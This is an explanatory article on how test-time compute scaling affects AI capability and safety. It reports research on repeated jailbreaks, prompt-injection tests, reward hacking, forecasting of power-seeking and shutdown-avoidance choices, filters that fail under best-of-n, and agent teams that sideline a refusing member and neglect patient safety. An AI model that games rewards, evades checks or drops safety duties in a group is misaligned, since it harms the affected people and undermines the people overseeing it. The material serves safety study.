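# Safety implications of test-time compute scaling for AI planning and reasoning

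## What test-time compute is and how it is spent

Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation an AI system uses to work on a task after training. Until about 2024, developers made language models more capable mainly by scaling up training. Since then, they have also let trained models work longer, make more attempts or compare more options before answering. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this use of compute with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

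A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights on enormous amounts of text so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. After that the weights stay fixed. To run the model, a user supplies some text and the model continues it one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, with a new pass through the network for each token. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximations that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and each pass at test time takes about 2 × N. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token, and a 10,000-token answer takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as a 100-token one.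 Training is done once, but the test-time computation is needed again for every question.

Early chat models began their answers straight away. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, working text in which it can try an approach, check it and abandon it. Developers teach this through reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a program that sends email. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the loop repeats. A run is one actual attempt at a task, including every step. The operator usually sets a budget, a cap on the tokens, money or time that the system may use on one task.

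### Three ways to spend more

Suppose someone asks an agent to book trains from Edinburgh to Vienna for under £300, arriving before a wedding on Saturday afternoon. The agent would use the least compute by writing down the first plausible itinerary and buying the tickets.

With more compute, the agent could write twenty itineraries independently and keep one, which is called parallel scaling. The result then depends heavily on how the agent chooses. A simple rule might be enough here, such as taking the cheapest itinerary that arrives in time, but many tasks have no such rule, and the agent has to fall back on a vote or a model's judgement.

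Serial scaling instead uses the tokens for one long chain of reasoning. The agent drafts an itinerary, notices that it leaves eleven minutes to cross Paris between stations, moves to an earlier train, finds that the fare is now £340, and starts looking at night trains. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that later computations in serial scaling rely on earlier ones, while parallel attempts stay independent until something combines them.

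The agent could also simulate how each option would play out before it buys anything. In one simulation, it buys the 9 o'clock ticket, the first train arrives half an hour late, the connection has already left, and the next one is on Sunday. It does the same for the other itineraries, then buys the ticket with the best predicted outcomes. Each such sequence of actions and results is a simulated rollout. Generating one requires a world model, the part of a system that predicts what follows from an action. In chess, the world model can be the exact rules of the game, but for European railways it is whatever the network has learned about late trains, so the comparison between tickets is only as good as that knowledge.

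Real systems mix these methods. A reasoning model can imagine outcomes inside a single chain of thought, and a search program can explore many imagined branches at once. The line between imagining and acting is clearer. A system can draft twenty itineraries using only tokens, but buying the tickets for all of them would cost real money. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had to design their benchmark in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* around this difference. On mathematics problems, their models could write several answers and discard all but one. On tasks inside simulated phone and office apps, where actions change the environment, the models drafted two or four plans and picked one to execute.

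In the same benchmark, the researchers priced every model call in dollars. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap reasoning model, solved 77% of the mathematics problems in one attempt, at about 5 cents each. With three candidate answers and another call to choose among them, it solved 87%, at about 18 cents each. More spending did not always help. When the researchers made the same model review its own progress every two turns on the app tasks, the number it completed fell from 78 to 55 out of 160.

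### Why equal gains cost more and more

A capability curve plots measured performance against the compute allowed. Where extra compute helps, each tenfold increase tends to add roughly the same number of points to the score. The formula is score = a + b × log10(compute), where b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase.

Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, gives figures from which one can work out b. Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI governance, studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 performed on hard competition mathematics. Reasoning chains up to 30 times as long added 28 percentage points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. Here is what that slope implies for an invented system that scores 40% at ten cents a task:

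| Budget per task | Score | Cost of each extra point since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 40% | |
| $1 | 59% | about 5 cents |
| $10 | 78% | about 47 cents |
| $100 | 97% | about $4.70 |

The first 19 points cost 90 cents per task and the last 19 cost $90. Put differently, every additional point raises the whole bill by about 13%, however large the bill already is. (The last row flatters the system. Scores cannot pass 100%, so real curves flatten near the top into an S.)

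Charts of these results usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where performance appears as a straight line that rises steadily. Ord points out in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) that such a line means compute must grow exponentially to keep progress constant. His starkest example is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that, in its most expensive setting, cost about $3,000 to run on a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3.

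There are fairly simple reasons to expect this shape. With parallel attempts, a problem that the model solves one time in ten takes about ten tries, and a problem it solves one time in a thousand takes about a thousand. If a test contains similar numbers of problems at each level of difficulty, every tenfold increase in attempts solves one more level. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes this pattern in practice, where each new problem often takes exponentially more compute once the easy ones are solved. The number of possible action sequences grows in a similar way when a model plans ahead. With ten options at each step, there are 100 two-step sequences and 1,000 three-step ones, so an exhaustive search needs ten times as much compute for each further step it looks ahead. Agents need more tokens for longer tasks, so each increase in budget lets them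 complete more of those tasks. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%.

With that last mechanism, a high token count can have two different causes, which *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates. An agent may use many tokens because someone wants a better result on a fixed task, or because the task is large, just as a long report takes a person more hours than an email. Only the first kind of token use moves a system along the curve for a given task.

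Exponential cost is also less of a barrier than it sounds if prices keep falling. In early 2025, Ord himself estimated that the compute cost of a given result drops by a factor of about 4 each year, which would erase a thousandfold gap in five years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, argues that the burden is temporary because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls so fast. The curve itself can change too. It may or may not keep rising at budgets per task well beyond those used in training (when it does, researchers call this compute extrapolation). Developers can also trade training compute and test-time compute against each other, using more test-time compute to get some of what they would otherwise get from training.

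### From game search to teams of agents

Game-playing programs used test-time compute long before language models did. A chess program searches through possible moves and replies, and it looks further ahead when given more time per move. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, combined this kind of search with a neural network. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, Forethought, 2025) treats it as a forerunner of current practice. Given a board position, the network produced probabilities for the next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Used alone, it played by something like intuition. The full program played much better because it called the network thousands of times per move while searching through possible continuations. DeepMind also used this test-time compute to improve training. It trained the network to predict what the search would conclude, put the improved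 network back into the search, and repeated the cycle.

The first common way to use test-time compute with language models was sampling and voting. *BatchParScale* (2026) traces it to self-consistency, a 2023 technique in which a model writes several chains of thought and the most frequent final answer is selected. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) used repeated sampling on a much larger scale. As the number of samples grew, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising, which was most useful where a computer could check the answers.

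OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model o1 on 12 September 2024, brought longer reasoning to wide attention. It charted o1's accuracy on AIME, a demanding American school mathematics exam, against compute on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the time the model spent thinking. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12% of the exam's problems. o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore added five or six points, on top of the gain from longer reasoning.

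OpenAI also argued that o1's chain of thought improves safety, because it lets people read the model's thinking and because a model that reasons about its safety rules follows them more robustly. On a set of difficult harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 71% for GPT-4o to 93% for o1-preview. The two models differ in their training as well as in how long they think, so the improvement may not come from test-time compute alone. In the same tests, OpenAI reported "interesting instances of reward hacking" (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). It chose not to show users the raw chains of thought.

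On the day o1 was released, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that it thought for seconds but that the company wanted later versions to think for hours, days or weeks (*o1*, 2024). In September 2026, OpenAI set teams of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The agents proved that the equations can. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, roughly 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours, which adds up to about 100 agent-years.

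The true figure is probably lower. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company moved agents over from other problems partway through, after a group of nearly 100 had spent about 50 hours solving a related question about fluids without viscosity. The run was both parallel and serial. Separate groups tried to prove or disprove different versions of the problem, and staff periodically collected the most useful insights and passed them between groups. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent if divided equally among all 10,000.

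Estimates of the cost differ, partly because they cover different amounts of work. OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the Navier–Stokes problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Live Science reports that they also said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. The programmer Simon Willison got the same figure by pricing all 300 billion tokens the agents used, across every problem they attempted, at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra. At those rates, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million.

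### Three horizons

People describe a system like this as working "over a long horizon", which can mean at least three things. Planning depth is how many steps ahead a system works out consequences before it chooses. Task horizon is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Goal horizon is how far into the future the system's objective gives weight to outcomes.

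For the agent booking trains, planning depth is how many connections ahead it checks before buying the first ticket. Its task horizon is how long a job it can finish, measured by the time a human travel agent would need, such as an hour or a day. Its goal horizon is how far into the future its objective extends, which could be until the traveller arrives in Vienna or could include keeping this customer for the next ten years.

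A system can easily plan ahead, have a long task horizon or care about the distant future without doing all three. AlphaGo Zero planned many moves ahead, but its objective gave no weight to anything after the end of the game. An agent that works through a week's invoices one at a time has a long task horizon but hardly plans. A system could also care about the distant future and act on that concern in a single step.

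Test-time compute directly affects planning depth, since a larger budget allows more or longer simulated rollouts. It can also lengthen the task horizon. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the best models' horizon on narrow cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14, at an 80% success rate. A larger budget does not by itself change a system's objective or lengthen its goal horizon, although it may let the system pursue distant outcomes that it previously had no means of reaching. Inferring that a system has longer-term goals because it can do longer tasks therefore requires a further premise, as does inferring shallow planning from short-term goals.

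Some argue that test-time scaling is a comparatively low-risk way to make AI more capable because it leaves the model's weights and objective unchanged, costs money on every use, and produces reasoning that people can read. Critics respond that deeper planning and longer runs let a system do more harm with the same flawed objective, and that a single test score at one compute budget can hide the danger. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown makes the second point about safety-relevant trends in general.

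## Parallel attempts and choosing among them

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is whatever remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem one time in a thousand, 1,000 attempts give it about a 63% chance of at least one success, because the probability that they all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A hundred attempts would give about a 10% chance, and 3,000 would give 95%.

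The same formula applies to rare harmful acts. If an agent deletes files it should have kept in one run out of a thousand, then 1,000 runs carry a 63% chance of at least one such deletion. A safety test of 100 runs would miss the problem about 90% of the time. Even 1,000 clean runs do not show that p is zero, because an agent with p = 0.3% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

### From one problem to many

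The formula holds for a single problem with a fixed p. Roberts and colleagues point out that using the average p of a whole test overestimates success. If a model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of the test, and no chance of solving the rest, the average p is 10%. That would suggest a 65% success rate after ten attempts, but the true rate is 45%, because more attempts don't help with the problems the model can't solve.

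Real tests contain problems of varying difficulty. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. For a tiny model with 160 million parameters, coverage (the share of problems that at least one sample solved) rose from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. Every model in the same family scored zero on a set of programming problems, however many samples the researchers drew. Where coverage did rise, it rose slowly enough that a power law often fit the curve.

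That is odd, because (1 − p)^k shrinks exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.5, ten attempts leave a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, and a hundred leave practically nothing. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The failure rate on each problem does fall exponentially, but the average across problems depends on how many have a p close to zero.

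The simplest case is a test whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − p)^k over that range gives exactly 1/(k + 1), so ten attempts leave 9% of problems unsolved and a hundred leave 1%. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the failures about tenfold, which is a power law. Roughly, k attempts solve the problems with p well above 1/k and leave those with p below it. If very hard problems are more common than in this even spread, failures fall more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the converse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law in the average failure rate implies that the distribution of p follows a power law near p = 0.

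Harmful outputs showed the same pattern in data from repeated jailbreaks, or attempts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, on 159 harmful prompts. As the number of attempts grew, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially for each prompt, while the average over prompts followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was the exception because attackers could break it on every prompt within the sampling budget, so no highly resistant prompts remained to slow the average's decline. For an attacker who wants one particular answer, the chance of repeated failure falls exponentially, regardless of how the benchmark average behaves.

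### Forecasting what a small test misses

A developer may test a model on a few hundred prompts and then release it to answer billions. Most of the danger can come from a few prompts that the test didn't include. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate that danger from the small test.

Any single answer is either harmful or not, so a test with no harmful answers seems to contain no information about how close the model came. But each prompt also has an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. Developers can measure this by sampling the same prompt many times or, for a specific piece of text, by reading off the probability the model assigns to it. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful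 answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the pass@k formula with a different p for each attempt. The total can be high even when every individual p is low.

To extrapolate, the researchers converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and kept the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that the score of the top one-in-n prompt should rise linearly with log n. So they fitted a line to those ten points and extended it to larger n.

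This method worked fairly well. In tests about dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of their forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close, and about a third were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin if a decision depends on whether the risk is 1% or 10%. But a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, and underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

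They also applied the method to unwanted actions. They generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job) and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the most important cases, where no prompt in the small test had raised that probability above 50%, the error was 14 points.

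A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it does as an agent. The method also assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones, which would not hold against an attacker who adapts to the model. The researchers checked the method only up to a thousandfold increase in scale.

### When every attempt acts, and when only one answer counts

The line between drafting and acting matters for safety as well as for cost. If a company starts 1,000 agents that can all send emails and edit files, one bad run is enough to do harm, and the 63% figure applies directly. If the system instead drafts 1,000 answers in isolation and uses only one, the other 999 do nothing. (An attempt that runs live commands while drafting belongs in the first group, even if the system later throws its answer away.)

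When a system returns only one of its drafts, the risk depends on how the selector chooses. Suppose again that one draft in a thousand is harmful, and that the model writes 1,000 drafts. A selector that picks at random returns a harmful draft 0.1% of the time, the same rate as a model that writes only one. A selector that picks a harmful draft whenever there is one returns one 63% of the time. A selector that always avoids harmful drafts returns one only if all 1,000 are harmful, which essentially never happens. Parallel scaling can therefore make a system far safer or far more dangerous than a single attempt, with no change to the model that writes the drafts.

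### Best-of-n

The standard selection method, best-of-n, draws n answers independently from the model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. This score is a proxy reward, an imperfect measure of what people want.

The usual measure of how far this moves the system from the original model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the new system's probability of returning an answer and the original model's, averaged over the answers the new system returns. A divergence of zero means that the probabilities have not changed.

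Line up all possible answers from the lowest score to the highest and let v be an answer's position, from 0 to 1. If no two answers tie, a single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on this line, so its density is 1. The best of n samples has density n × v^(n−1), which crowds towards the top. The divergence is then

∫₀¹ n v^(n−1) ln(n v^(n−1)) dv = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Each further tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

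For real language models, this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves bounds on the true value. The formula's derivation assumes that the model never gives the same answer twice, but models often repeat themselves. If a model gives the same answer every time, best-of-n changes nothing and the divergence is zero.

Best-of-n only returns answers that the original model could have written, but it can make a rare answer up to n times more likely. The divergence of 5.9 nats is an average, so it doesn't measure the change in any one answer's probability. With n = 1,000, an answer that the model writes one time in a thousand becomes the system's answer 63% of the time if the reward model scores it above everything else.

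### Pushing a proxy too far

The highest-scoring answer is not always the best one, and a larger n can do harm because it gives the system more chances to find answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, selected answers by a proxy's score, and then scored the selected answers with the gold model.

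The gold score first rose with n and later fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, the results for best-of-n fitted

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats), and it held. Larger proxies and more preference data both gave better gold scores.

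Random noise explains only part of this. If the proxy's score equals true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, then choosing the top score selects partly for luck, so the gain in true quality is smaller than the gain in score but never negative. Gao and colleagues conclude from the observed decline that the errors must have some other shape, or that another mechanism is also involved. A few answers with greatly inflated scores would be enough to cause the decline, since a large search tends to find them.

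In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much can be gained by optimizing against a proxy trained on M preference comparisons. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where K is the allowed divergence. Allowing more divergence therefore increases the gain until K reaches about ln M, after which the amount of preference data limits it. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

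For best-of-n, K grows roughly as ln n, so the two limits meet when n is very roughly equal to the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. Drawing more samples than that uses compute without adding useful information about what people want. Raising the ceiling also requires many more comparisons. The ceiling grows with the square root of the logarithm of M, so doubling it means raising M to the fourth power. A developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion.

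### Safety hacking

Many systems put a safety filter in front of the reward model to remove dangerous answers before the reward model chooses among the rest. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied what happens when the filter occasionally makes mistakes. Their system draws N answers, discards those the filter rates unsafe, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. Safety hacking occurs when the returned answer is unsafe.

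The outcome depends on how often safe and unsafe answers get very high reward scores. For any score t, let A(t) be the chance that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let B(t) be the chance that it is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t. Wachi and colleagues proved that if t can rise with the number of samples N so that N × A(t) shrinks to zero while N × B(t) grows without limit, the probability of returning an unsafe answer tends to 100%. This means that, with enough samples, the system will almost certainly return an unsafe answer if unsafe answers that pass the filter far outnumber safe ones at the highest scores.

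In the simplest case, 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The system then fails whenever it draws at least one of them, so the pass@k formula again gives the failure rate, which is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. The researchers also constructed cases where a large enough N makes failure nearly certain even though the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small.

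Wachi and colleagues simulated a case in which 39% of samples were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe but passed it, and 60% were correctly rejected. They gave the unsafe 1% much noisier reward scores than the safe 39%. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. When both groups had equally noisy scores, that share fell to zero by 32 samples, so the increase in samples alone did not cause the rise.

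The experiment with language models produced a much smaller effect. It used 714 harmful prompts and 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and another classifier judged which were truly unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the share of unsafe answers among those returned rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With the Skywork reward model and the same answers and filter decisions, it fell to 6.8%.

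At N = 256, the system failed in 1.6% of cases because no safe answer passed the filter, whichever reward model it used. In another 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, it failed because the reward model scored an unsafe answer above an available safe one. With ShieldGemma as the filter and Beaver still ranking the answers, the rise was smaller, from 12.1% to 14.8%.

The prompts were adversarial and the judge was fallible, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. The reversal between the two reward models is more useful because it shows that the filter's error rate alone is not enough to predict whether more samples will make a system safer. That prediction also requires knowing how the reward model ranks the filter's mistakes.

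Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling as a remedy. The system caps extreme reward scores, then picks at random among the remaining candidates, giving more weight to higher scores. No candidate can get more than a fixed multiple of the average weight, so the failure rate has a ceiling that does not rise with N. In the simulation, the rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every budget.

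The remedy still returns some unsafe answers because it cannot detect those that passed the filter. It also gives up some of the benefit of choosing the best answer, which can make it less safe than plain selection when the reward model ranks well. With Skywork at N = 256, the method returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, against 6.8% for plain selection. The proofs cover only independent samples. In a search guided by a value estimate, each step depends on earlier scores, and the researchers suspect that this could amplify the filter's errors more strongly.

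### Selection by an exact verifier

Some selectors score attempts, and a larger search can turn up a wrong answer with an inflated score. A proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. With Lean, the most widely used checker, a problem is solved whenever at least one sample is a correct proof, so all the coverage gained from extra samples improves performance.

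Brown and colleagues found that on mathematics problems with no automatic checker, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when a vote or a reward model had to pick the final answer, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.41%, so selection missed an available correct answer on more than half the problems. On real software bugs, where a program could run each project's tests, 250 attempts raised the share fixed from 15.9% to 56%.

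Software tests are weaker than proof checkers because they cover only the cases somebody thought to write down. Even a perfect proof checker establishes only that the proof matches the formal statement, and somebody still has to get the statement right. Reliable checking removes the risk of over-optimising a proxy, but it makes repeated attempts fully effective for harmful tasks as well as useful ones. For example, an attacker trying to break into a computer has an exact check, because they can see whether the break-in worked.

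### Agents that work together

The attempts discussed so far were made without access to each other, whereas agents in a team divide up a task and build on each other's work. A team could be safer for the same reason that pass@k rises with k. If nine agents each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, at least one would notice it 96% of the time.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found the opposite tendency. They compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. On average, the teams did better at the business goal and worse on ethics, partly because single agents refused more often. In a team, when one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Most of the gap remained without the refusals.

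Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In their software tasks, a manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each to a separate coder agent. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another. In each run, all nine agents used the same Claude model. The researchers ran the experiment with five different models, typically repeating each setup about 30 times.

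In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that could attract more views by promoting misinformation, and the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored than a single agent running the same model.

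| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer could not have predicted either gap from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on the other task. On ten consulting tasks, the researchers found a clear gap with Opus 4.1 and smaller or less consistent ones with the other models.

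Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. They had a model read every transcript and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Averaged across the models, at least one agent noticed the harm in only 27% of team runs. The coders mostly stuck to their assigned parts, which is sensible for a coder but left nobody checking the whole program.

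Overall, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points. They did not assign those behaviours at random, so this result suggests a cause but does not prove it. On the news recommender, the same adjustment explained only about 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant. The study also does not isolate the effect of extra compute, because nine agents also organise the work differently from one.

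The researchers tried a group chat, review by other coders, review by dedicated reviewers, and safety-focused review, but none of these worked reliably. In the sepsis task, telling every coder they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also failed to close the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's code, helped much more on that task. The most reliable fix combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification did not make agents test more, so it probably helped by making each part of the program more cautious.

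With both measures, teams caught sepsis cases at a rate 32 points higher than ordinary teams and slightly higher than single agents. On the news recommender, the two measures together brought four of the five models to within a few points of a single agent, but Opus 4.6 remained eight points behind.

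## Longer reasoning and its effects on behaviour

A model working alone can also use more compute by reasoning for longer before it answers. Developers teach this mainly through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests.

In a common version, the model writes several chains of thought for the same problem, and a program checks each final answer. Suppose two of eight answers are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. The training algorithm then changes the weights so that the text of the two successful chains becomes more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and that of the six failed chains less likely, in proportion to 0.25. Over a very large number of problems, this strengthens whatever habits tend to come before right answers, without anyone having to write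 examples of good reasoning.

Training that rewards correct answers can teach a model to check its answer and try again. Suppose each approach to a problem has an independent 40% chance of working, and the model can always tell when it has failed. A chain of thought with room for two approaches then succeeds 64% of the time, and one with room for three succeeds 78% of the time. Chains that include a check and a fresh start therefore receive more reward, so they become more common and the average chain gets longer. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek saw backtracking and error correction emerge this way when they trained the reasoning model R1.

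The gain depends on how well the model detects its own mistakes. If it detects only half of them, trying two approaches gives a 52% success rate, and trying more can't raise it above about 57%, because the model stops at the first mistake it fails to detect.

Because the program checks only the final answer, a chain of reasoning that reaches the correct answer through a false step gets the same reward as a sound one. The reward also doesn't reflect whether the model should have helped with the request, so developers have to teach that separately.

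### Setting the length

Users have some control over how long a model reasons. OpenAI's o-series models offer low, medium and high effort settings. Anthropic's Claude models and many open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) let developers limit the number of reasoning tokens or switch reasoning off.

These controls are fairly loose. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found only a modest correlation between the budget they asked for and the number of tokens a model used. *s1* (2025), a study of simple ways to extend reasoning, scores each method's control by how often the token count stays within the researchers' limits. One of its models correctly answered 57% of the questions on a 2024 AIME exam with about 7,300 thinking tokens. Every method eventually stopped improving, or failed because the researchers could not control the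 length or the model ran out of room in its context window, the most text it can take in at once.

### Gains beyond the training budget

Extra reasoning tokens may stop improving a model's answers beyond the chain length used in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) gives the example of a model trained with chains of up to 100,000 tokens. Its answers might improve only up to that length, or they might keep improving at a million tokens or more, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. The same distinction applies to other learned ways of using compute, such as adding agents to a team.

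Using the longest chain in training as the dividing line would make the definition too sensitive to outliers. Imagine a model that trains on a million problems with 10,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens altogether, plus one problem on which it spends 50 million. That one problem can't teach it much about reasoning at such length. Tillman therefore draws the line at N, the 99th percentile of training compute, which means that 99% of all the compute goes to tasks that use N or less each. The outlier accounts for only 0.5% of the total, so N is 10,000 tokens. (Tillman counts arithmetic operations, but for a given model these rise roughly in line with tokens.)

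Two numbers then describe how well a method extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with what the earlier trend predicts. If f is a curve fitted to the results up to N, then p at a larger budget x is the number that satisfies

measured performance = f(N) + p × (f(x) − f(N))

Suppose the invented model above scores 50% at N, and its score had been rising by 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens:

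| Tokens per task | Score predicted by the earlier trend | Measured score | Slope p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (N) | 50% | 50% | |
| 100,000 | 60% | 57% | 0.7 |
| 200,000 | 63% | 58% | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 58% | 0.4 |

The score stops rising at 200,000 tokens, so the ceiling is 20. If the slope, p, is 1, the earlier trend continues unchanged. If p is zero, the extra tokens have no effect, and if it is negative, they make the answers worse.

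Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 gained little beyond their training budgets, and that AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can rarely check this, because companies don't publish how much compute each training task used. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined. That is compatible with compute extrapolation, since performance could level off well after N.

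Longer reasoning raises concerns about a model's behaviour as well as its ability. Training gives the model almost no feedback on reasoning beyond a certain length, so good behaviour in short chains is weaker evidence of how it will behave in very long ones.

### Resisting manipulation

Some of the best evidence that longer reasoning improves behaviour comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured how often attackers could make o1-preview and o1-mini disobey their instructions. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked stretch of text written by the attacker. The attacker might try to make it answer 42 or add one to the right answer.

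Attacks generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The same happened when a browsing agent answered questions from a web page that contained hostile instructions. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks or warned them what to expect. Developers normally defend a model by training it on known attacks, which leaves it exposed to new ones and often makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

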